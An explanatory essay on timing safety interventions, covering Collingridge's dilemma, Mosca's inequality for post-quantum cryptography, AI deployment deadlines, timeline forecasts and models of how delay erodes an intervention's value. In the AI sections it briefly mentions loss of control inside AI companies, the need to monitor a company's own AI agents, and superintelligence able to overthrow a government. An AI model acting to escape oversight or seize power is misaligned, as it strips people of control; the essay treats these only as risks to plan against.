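# How the value of safety interventions depends on lead time before deployment

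## What lead time is and why safety work depends on it

Lead time is the time between the start of work on a safety measure and the deployment of the technology. How much lead time a measure needs depends largely on how easily people can change the technology after deployment. A phone maker can send a fix for a software flaw to nearly every phone overnight, but a harmful board built into a wall stays there for perhaps fifty years, because removing it means opening the wall. If boards of all ages are in use and owners replace them only when they wear out, a ban on new boards removes about 2 per cent of the old ones a year, so four-fifths remain after ten years.

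### The basic terms

An intervention is any deliberate step to reduce harm from a technology, such as a standard, a software fix, a law or a piece of research. Deployment is the point at which someone puts a system to real use. The technology's spread among users after that, called diffusion, is usually slow at first, then fast, and then levels off. The installed base is all the units or copies in use at a given moment, and retrofitting means adding a safety measure to them. The cost of retrofitting ranges from almost nothing for a phone to a good deal for a wall.

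A technology is locked in when it has become hard to change because other things depend on it. This is a different obstacle from slow replacement. A board in a wall may be awkward to remove, but little else relies on it, whereas filling stations, road networks and whole suburbs have been built around cars.

Implementation time runs from the start of an intervention until it reduces harm in practice, which is usually well after a legislature passes the law or an engineer finishes the fix. The latest useful start is the last date on which work can begin and still take effect before the harm, so it equals the date the harm begins minus the implementation time. Suppose a product goes on sale in January 2029, its harm begins in January 2030, and a safety standard takes three years to draft, adopt and enforce. Work on the standard must begin by January 2027. A team that starts on that date has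 a lead time of two years before the product goes on sale, one year less than it needs to cover every unit. The standard will take effect in time to prevent the harm, but the team will have to retrofit the units sold in the first year. The value of most interventions decays, meaning that it falls as people put off the start. Buying time means delaying a dangerous capability, or its use, so that safety work has longer to take effect.

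"Early", "on time" and "late" describe when an intervention takes effect relative to diffusion and harm. An early intervention takes effect before deployment or while the installed base is still small. An on-time intervention takes effect later in diffusion but before the harm it addresses begins. A late intervention takes effect after the harm has begun. It can still limit further harm, but it reaches existing units only by retrofit. The number of years since launch is a poor guide to which term applies, because leading AI systems gained a large installed base in what is a short time for most technologies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counted at least 700 million weekly users of these systems about three years after the launch of ChatGPT.

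### Collingridge's dilemma

Even if acting early is easier, people seldom know at that stage what to act on. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy at Aston University, set out the standard version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

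*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 manufacturers and governments could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution, the problems with leaded petrol or the changes in social life. By the time anyone could observe these effects, decades later, the car had become very hard to change.

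Several things make late control hard. Developed technologies depend on one another, so changing one means changing many others. Parson stresses in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that people and firms that profit from a technology gather around it and defend it. Genus and Stirling draw two more obstacles from Collingridge's work. Competitors perfect the same design instead of exploring others, and experts with a stake in that design shield it from criticism. Forecasts can also entrench a technology. In what Collingridge called the hedging circle, energy planners who expect demand to grow build large power stations to be safe, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand then grows as forecast.

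The word "slow" in his summary matters as much as "costly". If control slows down as a technology spreads, an intervention takes longer to implement the later it starts. A standard that takes two years to introduce among ten manufacturers may take six among a thousand, so anyone who uses the two-year figure to calculate the latest useful start date will set that date too late.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, observe that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. Installed base, which people can count, and onset of harm, which they can at least estimate, make these terms somewhat more specific.

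### His remedy, and what it costs

Collingridge did not think his dilemma was insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out, and most of his book is about how to deal with it. In popular use, however, the dilemma has come to mean that the problem is nearly hopeless. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) describes it as the extreme difficulty of putting genies back in their bottles.

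Collingridge had little faith in better prediction. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he took error to be unavoidable and looked for ways to make decisions easy to correct. He defined a decision as easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and at low cost, and when the damage is small and they can undo it quickly. He regarded this rule as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open. In practice, these rules favour many small units over a few very large ones, and designs with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less money. Long construction times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure are warning signs. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

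Building a system to accept updates shortens the time needed to implement safety interventions that nobody has designed yet. A phone that accepts updates is safer than one that does not, even though its maker cannot know which flaws will turn up.

Collingridge accepted that flexibility has drawbacks. Small units give up economies of scale, and monitoring for errors costs money even when there are none. Liebert and Schmidt add that taking his criteria seriously could end the development of new technologies.

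### Critics

Croy argues that Collingridge's pessimism about prediction also undermines his remedy. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could work out what it would cost to monitor for it, or how much to spend on keeping the car easy to change. Developers can put only some of their resources into detecting and correcting errors, and to decide how much, they need some idea of how bad the errors will be. Collingridge had a partial answer, which was that people can judge a system's flexibility by examining the system, without knowing how it will fare in the world. That seems right for ranking two designs, since an engineer can tell which one will accept an update. But it does not settle how much extra to pay for the more flexible design, and on that question Croy has the stronger case. Croy holds that prediction is a matter of degree (the effects of an electric car in 1990 were far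 easier to foresee than those of a car in 1908) and that developers should include some easily corrected options among those they pursue, without requiring all of them to be easily corrected.

Parson disputes the first half of the dilemma. A new technology often does harm by familiar routes, such as combustion, waste or known toxic materials, and regulators who understand the route can act before they understand the product: "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." Where the routes are poorly understood, strong control can compensate. Collingridge treated nuclear power as the clearest case of his dilemma, yet the United States has had one large commercial reactor failure, at Three Mile Island in 1979, with a projected death toll of zero. Parson credits layers of redundant protection and a small number of competently run plants. He grants that a few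 decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters, and that waste and weapons material remain unsolved problems.

This criticism narrows the dilemma but does not remove it. Parson concedes that the tension between knowledge and control is real and widespread, and finds it hardest to manage where the route to harm is newly discovered, where the harm depends on how people choose to use a technology, or where the technology is broad and loosely defined, as artificial intelligence is. Some AI risks, however, are better understood than others. Bengio and colleagues report robust evidence on AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities, but rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks from capabilities that do not exist yet. The need for more knowledge is therefore a much weaker excuse for waiting to act on the first two than on risks from future capabilities.

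Other critics, among them Ron Johnston in 1984, objected that Collingridge wrote as if technology and society were separate, with society steering from outside. Collingridge replied in 1985 that the story of technology obviously includes its social and institutional side. His reply is fair, but the objection is useful in practice because it draws attention to the long middle period when researchers, firms and users are still working out what a technology is for. Interventions in this period can draw on some evidence before the technology is fully locked in.

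### Why no general rule about starting will do

As a technology spreads, each new user adds evidence about what it does, but also adds to the installed base that an intervention must reach. Starting earlier therefore makes change easier but less well targeted than starting later. The better time to start depends on how quickly the evidence and the installed base each grow.

Whether it is better to act now or wait can depend on how fast the number of units in use grows. In a hypothetical case, a product has 1,000 units in use, and a retrofit costs £10 a unit. Its makers have a 20 per cent chance of picking the right fix today and an 80 per cent chance in five years. Acting now costs £10,000, or £50,000 per expected success. If the number of units doubles every year, it reaches 32,000, and waiting raises the cost per expected success to £400,000. If it grows by only 10 per cent a year, it reaches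 about 1,600, and waiting lowers the cost per expected success to about £20,000. These figures exclude any harm done during the five years, which would strengthen the case for acting now, and any damage from a wrong fix, which would weaken it.

Starting as early as possible is a mistake when diffusion is slow and knowledge is arriving quickly, but waiting for that knowledge fails when diffusion is faster. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes an extreme version of the second failure, in which harms cascade through a complex system. Acting early on limited information might prevent these harms, while better-informed action later may no longer work.

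In AI policy, Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data leave society exposed. UNRIC's *AI explained*, from the United Nations' regional information centre, adds that the technology may have moved on by the time enough data exist. An AI regulator may then have good evidence about a model that few people still use, whereas Collingridge's late regulator at least knew what was wrong with the car. Legal institutions are also slow, which lawyers call the pacing problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats this as compounding Collingridge's dilemma. When the UN (2026) released the preliminary report of its scientific panel on AI on 1 July, it warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

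### Where the deadlines fall for an AI model

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as questions, into outputs, such as answers. Most models learn to do this from data, and training stores what they learn by adjusting numbers called parameters, or weights. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the developer runs huge amounts of general data through the model. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages, called post-training, shape the model's behaviour, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer. An intervention that changes the pretraining data therefore has an earlier deadline than one that changes post-training.

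Deployment can also come earlier than it appears to. Bengio and colleagues distinguish external deployment, to customers or the public, from internal deployment, in which a company uses the system itself. If a harm could arise inside the company, lead time ends at internal deployment, which may happen before outsiders know the model exists.

A developer's options after release depend on who holds the model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for all users at once. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall or update the copies. Users can also strip out its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading closed ones. A filter on a company's servers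 may therefore contain a dangerous capability for only those months, until a downloadable model offers the same capability without the filter.

### From a deadline to a decision

Judging an intervention by its timing takes six steps. The figures below come from one invented example, a safety standard for a product that will sell 10,000 units a month and can cause harm from the first sale.

1. Date the deadline. The product goes on sale in 18 months. For AI the date is usually a range, since forecasters disagree about when a given capability will arrive.
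2. Time the intervention. Drafting takes 9 months, approval 6 and adoption 9, which makes 24 months in all.
3. Estimate the loss from delay. The standard arrives 6 months after the first sale, by which time 60,000 unprotected units are in use. Every further month of delay adds 10,000.
4. Check the estimate against past cases. If similar standards took 36 months, the gap is 18 months and the number of unprotected units is 180,000.
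5. Apply the method to AI. The date of first sale gives way to several dates: the start of pretraining, internal deployment, public release and the publication of weights.
6. Choose. Compare the harm that the standard would prevent with what the same money and people could prevent elsewhere, for example by retrofitting the units already sold or by buying time. On the 24-month estimate, postponing the launch by 6 months would protect as many units as finishing the standard 6 months sooner.

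## Estimating the time available and the time an intervention needs

Judging whether an intervention can still work requires comparing how long it takes with how long remains. The best-known way of doing this comes from cryptography. A large quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, would use quantum physics to solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers can, and it could break public-key cryptography. Computers use public-key methods to agree on a secret key over an open network (key establishment) and to prove who sent a message (digital signatures). Michele Mosca (2015) argued in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* that organisations must replace these methods before such a machine exists, and even earlier where data must stay secret for a long time.

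### Mosca's inequality

Mosca's test uses three durations. Let x be how long data must stay secret, y how long it takes to migrate to new encryption, and z the time until a code-breaking quantum computer exists. If x + y > z, the migration has started too late to protect all the data.

An organisation keeps sending messages under the old encryption until its migration ends, y years from now, and the last of those messages must stay secret for another x years. The old encryption therefore has to hold for x + y years, but it will hold for only z years.

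Suppose that in December 2026 a hospital has records that must stay secret for 10 years, that migration takes 8 years, and that the machine is 12 years away. Then x + y is 18, which is 6 more than z. The machine arrives in December 2038, when any record sent after December 2028 will still be sensitive. To protect all its records, the hospital would have to finish migrating by December 2028, which means it needed to start by December 2020. If it starts now, it will finish in December 2034, and once the machine arrives, an eavesdropper will be able to read records sent during the six years before that finish while they are still sensitive.

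The latest useful start is z − x − y years from today, and a negative result means that the date has passed. The result can differ between systems in the same organisation. Appointment data that must stay secret for only two years need 2 + 8 = 10 years of protection, so the hospital could wait until December 2028 to start on them. Even if the project as a whole is late, the hospital can still protect some data by choosing which systems to move first. If it starts with medical records and can move that one system in two years, then 10 + 2 = 12 and the records are just safe.

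### Why the deadline comes before the machine

An eavesdropper can copy encrypted traffic today, store it, and decrypt it once a quantum computer exists. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The owner of the data cannot retrofit stronger protection, because they cannot re-encrypt a copy that someone else holds. The harm begins when the quantum computer exists, but it must be prevented at least x years before then.

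If data must stay secret for ten years and a quantum computer that can break today's encryption arrives in 2031, that last chance was in 2021, before any standard replacement existed. The day such a computer arrives is usually called "Q-Day", and the physicist Shohini Ghose says in *Q-Day has already begun. Are you ready?* (Caballar, 2026) that it is "in a sense, in the past".

Digital signatures leave more time. An attacker has to forge a signature while people still rely on it, so for most signatures x is close to zero and the migration only has to finish before the machine arrives. Even so, according to the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing*, cryptography is a building block that takes many years to replace, whereas engineers can patch an ordinary software bug once they find it.

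### The post-quantum migration

The mathematician Peter Shor published the code-breaking method in 1994, and researchers held the first conference on encryption that would resist it in 2006. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for candidate algorithms in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. On 27 October 2026, it published its final timetable for retiring the old methods in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026).

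NIST will deprecate the old public-key methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Encryption Consulting explains that "deprecated" methods are discouraged but still permitted with restrictions, while "disallowed" methods are no longer approved. The 2030 date covers every approved key size (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*). For the most sensitive US federal systems, a presidential order of June 2026 sets firmer deadlines of 31 December 2030 for key establishment and 31 December 2031 for digital signatures. NIST said these deadlines "leave little margin" (quoted in Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

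Other targets range from 2028 to 2035. Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft aim to finish by 2029, and Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK have set milestones between 2028 and 2030 for critical government systems. TechRadar's *The quantum countdown* gives the targets for complete migration as 2034 for the G7 and 2035 for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

An estimate of y should run until most of the systems at risk are using the new method. A common mistake is to count only until a standard is published. In 2016, someone planning this work would have estimated 8 years by counting to the publication of the standards, but 19 by counting to the end of 2035, when the old methods lose their approval. If the machine arrives in 2031, the work finishes seven years early by the first estimate and four years late by the second.

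Cloudflare, which carries about a quarter of internet traffic, gives some idea of how long a capable and willing organisation needs. According to Caballar, it began exploring the new cryptography in 2017, so its 2029 target implies twelve years of work, five of them after the standards came out. A firm that starts in 2027 can use finished standards and other people's software, but it lacks the seven years of preparation Cloudflare had before the standards came out. Five years therefore looks optimistic for such a firm, and would take it to 2032.

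Estimates of z are much weaker than estimates of y. Nobody had demonstrated a code-breaking machine as of November 2026, according to The Quantum Space's *PQC Migration* (2026). Coker reports that Microsoft and other technology companies warn that one could appear within five years, or by about the end of 2031. They are warning about what is possible, and Microsoft has an interest in the subject as well as expertise, because it builds quantum computers. If a machine does appear at the end of 2031, a secret sent through a sensitive federal system just before the 2030 deadline would be safe for only a year. Systems that wait until 2035 would spend four years sending messages that an attacker could read immediately.

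In April 2015, in a statement quoted in Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?*, Mosca put the chance that a quantum computer would break some fundamental public-key method at 1 in 7 by 2026 and 1 in 2 by 2031. The absence of such a machine in 2026 is consistent with his estimate, which gave that outcome a probability of 6 in 7, but it lowers the chance for 2031 from 50 per cent to about 42 per cent (5/14 divided by 6/7). This calculation accounts only for the passage of time, so a planner should adjust the result for what engineers have achieved since 2015.

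### Choosing the deadline for AI

Cryptographers at least agree on which event sets their deadline, but for an AI model the deadline could be any of several events, depending on the harm to be prevented.

The table uses invented dates for a single model and an intervention that takes six months. A comparable open-weight model appears six months after the model's public release, in line with the Singapore Consensus's estimate of several months.

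| Deadline | Harms it governs | Invented date | Latest useful start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Loss of control inside the company, unsafe automation of AI research | April 2027 | October 2026 |
| Public release | Misuse by customers, such as fraud | August 2027 | February 2027 |
| Comparable open-weight model | Misuse that the original developer's filters cannot stop | February 2028 | August 2027 |
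| Mass adoption | Job losses, dependence on the technology | February 2030 | August 2029 |

A team that begins in January 2027 will finish three months after internal use starts and a month before public release. Whether it should go ahead depends on what the intervention does. A filter on customers' requests is still worth building, but a method for monitoring the company's own AI agents will not cover their first three months of work.

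The open-weight date can come soon after a model's release. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), the model scored 55 on an index of general ability, against 53 for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, all closed models from leading US developers. A general index is weak evidence of any particular dangerous skill, so a planner needs to estimate the gap between open and closed models for the skill in question.

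Theft can bring the deadline forward, as interception does for encryption. A stolen training method keeps its value after the company improves its security, and the thief can use it later with more computing power. Security measures therefore have to be in place when a secret worth stealing first exists, which may be well before the company has a dangerous model. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center and a member of OpenAI's board, argues in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that because of the risk of theft, developers should pause further progress on algorithms until they can protect both their weights and their research secrets.

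### When forecasters expect the deadlines

Most prominent forecasts predict when a capability will first appear. This usually happens inside a company, so the forecast dates are closest to the internal-use deadline. To estimate any of the other three deadlines, a planner has to add the time until release, imitation or adoption.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

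Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. They take this to mean that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7 times. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November. When restricted to futures that match the new figure, their full model predicts that the superhuman researcher will arrive in February 2027, while simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several depend on the same estimates of how much AI is helping researchers. METR would also not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

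Other forecasters give later dates or lower odds, often for slightly different milestones. Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, if nothing slows development, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist by about November 2027. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that artificial general intelligence was two to three years away, which means between late 2028 and late 2029. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he expects superintelligence by 2030.

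Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has the longest timeline of this group. In a debate published by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and gave 2040 as the median date for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put that chance above 50 per cent. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving AI research when the supply of computer chips stays fixed. Kokotajlo thinks automated research will probably speed up progress a lot, whereas Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make a long-running feedback loop likely.

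The record of past forecasts gives some reason to favour the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. In August 2025 Todd had predicted a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94 per cent by September. In December 2024 the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

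Company leaders erred slightly in the other direction. According to Todd, what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. If one of them says in December 2026 that a capability is six months away, a planner should therefore expect it between June 2027 and June 2028. The latest useful start date for a one-year intervention is then between June 2026 and June 2027.

Todd's results should move a planner towards somewhat earlier dates, but eighteen months is too short a test to settle a forecast about 2040. The errors were also larger for capabilities than for their effects on the economy. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 per cent. They correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. An intervention aimed at job losses may have considerably more time than one aimed at internal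 use.

### Using a range of deadlines

With forecasts this far apart, a planner should estimate the chance that the deadline will fall before each of several dates, rather than pick a single date, and then find the date on which the intervention will take effect.

The table does this for AI that outperforms human experts at virtually all tasks. In the early view, the January 2028 figure is the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, and the January 2029 figure reflects Kokotajlo's answer of more than 50 per cent. The late view uses Erdil's 20 per cent for January 2029. The remaining figures are rough guesses, and the last column gives the two views equal weight.

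| Chance that the deadline falls before | Early view | Late view | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| January 2029 | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| January 2031 | 80% | 30% | 55% |

On the equal mix, a two-year project that starts in January 2027 has a 60 per cent chance of finishing in time, and a four-year project has a 45 per cent chance. Someone persuaded by Todd's results might give the early view two-thirds of the weight, which would lower these chances to 53 and 37 per cent.

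Many planners instead treat the median deadline as certain. In the equal mix, the median is about May 2030. A planner who relied on that date would approve a three-year project that finishes four months before it and reject a four-year project that finishes eight months after it. But the three-year project has about a 53 per cent chance of finishing in time, and the four-year project has about a 45 per cent chance. If the four-year project would prevent twice as much harm, it is clearly the better choice.

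The distribution needs regular revision. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the group's forecasts had become only slightly shorter by August. They then shortened sharply in November, so a plan based on the August figures was out of date within three months.

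### Allowing for overruns

Implementation time also needs a range, because projects often take longer than planned and seldom take much less. Suppose the two-year project above has an even chance of taking four years instead. On the equal mix, its chance of finishing in time falls from 60 per cent to about 53 per cent, the average of 60 and 45. On the early view, it falls from 40 to 30 per cent, a loss of one quarter.

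Under Mosca's inequality, each extra year of migration makes the latest useful start date a year earlier. If the hospital's migration takes twelve years instead of eight, it should have begun in December 2016, when NIST was only just asking for candidate algorithms. In September 2026, *How seriously is your business taking the 'Q-Day' threat* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reported that many businesses were still unprepared and that experts had started to talk about limiting the damage.

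Planners can reduce this error by checking y against finished projects of the same kind. If only a plan exists, they should test the decision with y increased by half. If a project is worth funding at two years but not at three, its funders should know before they commit the money that the decision depends on the schedule.

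## Calculating how much an intervention loses with each year of delay

Most interventions finished after deployment still achieve something, because people go on using the product after the fix arrives. How much they achieve depends on how fast use is growing and how quickly the fix reaches units already in use. A planner therefore needs to estimate this value as well as the chance of finishing in time, unless a late intervention would achieve nothing.

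### A model of spread and harm

Suppose that a product goes on sale in year 0 and that its use follows a logistic curve, the usual mathematical description of diffusion:

N(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.5(t − 10)))

N(t) is use after t years as a share of its final level, and e is about 2.718. The 10 is the year in which use reaches half its final level. The 0.5 is the growth rate, which means use grows by about 65 per cent a year while there are still few owners. Use is 8 per cent of its final level in year 5, 92 per cent in year 15 and 99 per cent in year 20.

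We assume that harm is proportional to use and count it over 30 years. One unit is the harm the product does in a year at full use. The harm between any two years is the area under the curve between them, which is the difference between the values at those years of H(t) = 2 ln(1 + e^(0.5(t − 10))), where ln is the natural logarithm. The values needed here are H(0) = 0.013, H(10) = 1.386 and H(30) = 20.000.

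This example compares two fixes that work equally well on any unit they reach. The first is an update that reaches every unit on the day it takes effect, roughly as an automatic software patch does. The second is a sales rule that covers only units sold from the day it takes effect, as most safety rules for cars do. Each year, owners replace one fifteenth of the old units that remain. The calculation below assumes the fix takes effect in year 10.

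1. With no fix, total harm is 20.000 − 0.013 = 19.987.
2. Harm before year 10 is 1.386 − 0.013 = 1.373, and neither fix can undo it.
3. The update prevents everything after year 10, which is 19.987 − 1.373 = 18.614, or 93 per cent of the total.
4. Under the sales rule, the old units start at 0.5 and shrink by a fifteenth a year. Over the remaining 20 years they do 0.5 × 15 × (1 − e^(−20/15)) = 5.523 of harm.
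5. The sales rule therefore prevents 18.614 − 5.523 = 13.091, or 65 per cent.

The same steps give the other rows of the table. The last two columns show how much less of the total harm, in percentage points, the fix prevents with one more year of delay.

| Fix takes effect in | Harm avoided by update | Harm avoided by sales rule | Lost by one more year: update | Lost by one more year: sales rule |
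|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 99% | 95% | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Year 10 | 93% | 65% | 2.8 | 8.7 |
| Year 15 | 74% | 30% | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Year 20 | 50% | 14% | 5.0 | 2.4 |

The whole gap between the two fixes comes from units already sold, which the sales rule leaves unprotected. In year 5 there are few of these, so the sales rule prevents nearly as much harm as the update. By year 15, the units already sold will go on to cause 44 per cent of all the harm in the model.

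The two fixes become urgent at different times. Delaying the update by a year allows the harm done in that year, so the loss grows with use and then settles at 5 points. Delaying the sales rule by a year allows all the harm that units sold in that year will go on to do, so the loss peaks when sales do, just after year 10. By year 20, hurrying the sales rule gains little, and the same effort would do more good reaching units already sold.

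Because the update also reaches old units, it would avoid as much harm in about year 17 as the sales rule does in year 10. A team that could have the rule ready by year 10 might therefore spend almost seven more years building an update instead and do no worse, provided it was confident that the update would reach everyone.

The dates in the table are when the fix takes effect, so work has to start earlier. If the work takes longer as the installed base grows, starting a year later loses more value than the table shows. For example, if each year of waiting adds three months to the work, a one-year delay in starting makes the fix arrive 15 months later, and the loss is about a quarter larger.

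### How far the figures depend on the assumptions

The replacement rule has only a small effect on the result. If every unit lasted exactly 15 years, the sales rule in year 10 would avoid 62 per cent of the harm instead of 65 per cent.

The end date matters more. Over 50 years, an update in year 20 avoids 75 per cent of the harm and the sales rule avoids 43 per cent. Over 30 years, the figures are 50 and 14 per cent. A late fix therefore looks much better for a product that people will use for 50 years than for one that will soon be replaced.

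The convenient assumption that harm is proportional to use is often wrong. Ecologists face the same problem with introduced species, whose populations also tend to follow a logistic curve. Ahmed, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting future damage costs of non‐native species*, fitted curves to the cost of damage by five mammals in Japan. For nutria and raccoons, damage rose with population density throughout, though less steeply at high densities. For Pallas's squirrel, the small Indian mongoose and the masked palm civet, damage stayed very low until the population passed a threshold, then rose steeply. Costs began to surge 40 to 80 years after the first sighting.

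Late action is worth more when harm has a threshold, because less of the harm has happened by the time the fix arrives. If harm in the model grows with the square of use, as it might when users mainly endanger one another, an update in year 15 avoids 82 per cent of it instead of 74. If harm rises quickly at first and then levels off (following 2N − N²), the update avoids 68 per cent. A threshold can also mislead people, because a long period with little harm looks much like evidence that the product is safe. Ahmed and colleagues found that 90 per cent of the expected long-term damage typically occurs within 10 to 20 years.

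### One irreversible event

The gradual loss in the table applies when harm comes from many separate units or incidents, so that preventing half of them is worth about half as much as preventing all of them. Some interventions are meant to prevent a single irreversible event, such as the theft of a secret or the publication of a model's weights. Their value stays the same until the event and then drops to zero. If the date of the event were known, such an intervention could be delayed until the latest useful start without losing any value, but any further delay would make it worthless.

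When the date is unknown, the expected value falls smoothly, because each year of delay adds to the chance that the event comes first. Suppose the event has a 10 per cent chance of happening in any year in which it has not happened yet. An intervention that takes effect after one year then has a 90 per cent chance of being in time, and one that takes effect after five years has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵). The first year of delay lowers the chance by 10 percentage points and the sixth by about 6. An update to a spreading product, by contrast, loses less value in the early years of delay than in later ones.

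A planner can tell which case applies by asking what the intervention would be worth the day after the first serious incident. A fix for a faulty heater would be worth almost as much as before, since the other heaters are still in people's homes. Work on keeping a formula secret is worth nothing once the formula is public, although limiting what people can do with it may still have value.

### Harm that outlasts its cause

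Some products keep doing harm after people stop using them because they leave behind things like persistent pollutants or encrypted messages that eavesdroppers have already copied.

The model can include this effect if each year of use adds to a stock that never shrinks and yearly harm is proportional to that stock. An update that stops all additions in year 5, 10, 15 or 20 then avoids 98, 85, 54 or 24 per cent of the harm over the 30 years, compared with 99, 93, 74 or 50 per cent in the original model. By year 20, ten years' worth of pollution has already built up, and it does harm every year for the rest of the period even though the update stops any more from being added.

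Real stocks usually shrink, so the true figure lies between the two sets. A planner can judge which set is closer by asking whether harm would stop soon after everyone stopped using the product. If the stock halves within a year or two, the original model is close enough. If it lasts for decades, the planner should use the lower figures and consider a second intervention to clean up the stock, because an earlier ban and a clean-up can substitute for each other.

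### When waiting adds value

An intervention can also gain value from delay if its designers are learning which fix works. Suppose the chance of choosing a fix that works is 60 per cent for one that takes effect in year 5, and rises by 10 points every five years. Multiplying this chance by the share of harm a working fix would avoid gives the share an intervention can be expected to avoid. For an update, this is 60 per cent in year 5, 65 per cent in year 10 and 59 per cent in year 15, so waiting until about year 10 is best. For the sales rule, the same chances give 57, 46 and 24 per cent, so its designers should act in year 5 on what they know. The sales rule loses more from delay because it doesn't reach products sold before it takes effect.

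This comparison assumes a single attempt. If the designers can replace an update that fails, they should start in year 5 and try again in year 10. If the second attempt has a 70 per cent chance of working, the expected harm avoided is 86 per cent, far more than with waiting. Better knowledge is therefore a reason to wait mainly when a first attempt would hinder a second.

Rules and equipment often do limit later choices, because governments find it awkward to reverse a law and firms cannot recover what they have spent on complying. In *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, the economist Charles Sims describes how two kinds of irreversibility conflict. Irreversible damage favours stricter policy than would otherwise be best, while sunk costs and political inflexibility favour looser policy. Sims says the second effect is often larger, and re-examines that result for cases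 in which damage becomes irreversible at an avoidable tipping point.

Delaying an intervention is much more attractive if the technology's deployment is delayed too. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that is scaling up a technology that may prove good or bad. The firm can never scale back down, and its interests differ from society's because it may capture more of the gains or bear less of the harm. People learn about the technology by doing, as more use reveals more effects, and by waiting, as time reveals effects at a given level of use. Learning by doing risks permanently spreading something dangerous, while learning by waiting postpones the benefits.

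The recommended policy caps how much the technology can grow in each period, and the regulator revises the cap as evidence comes in. The cap leaves society at least as well off on average as if the regulator had controlled the technology directly using only its own information. This holds whatever the firm knows privately and however far its interests diverge from society's within the model's assumptions. Of the policies with this guarantee, the cap is the only one the regulator never has reason to abandon later. If the firm grows more slowly than the cap allows, society is no worse off on average, because the technology can still be stopped at a lower level.

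Koh and Sanguanmoo add that their model can cover safety work by letting a bad technology become a good one at a rate that falls as the technology spreads. Slower adoption then lets people learn more about the risks and gives them longer to reduce them. This does not support a regulator postponing a decision while use keeps growing at full speed.

Before delaying an intervention to learn more, a planner should be able to name a finding that would change which intervention to choose, estimate when it will arrive, and use the table to find how much value the delay would lose. If no finding would change the choice, the delay has no benefit to offset that loss.

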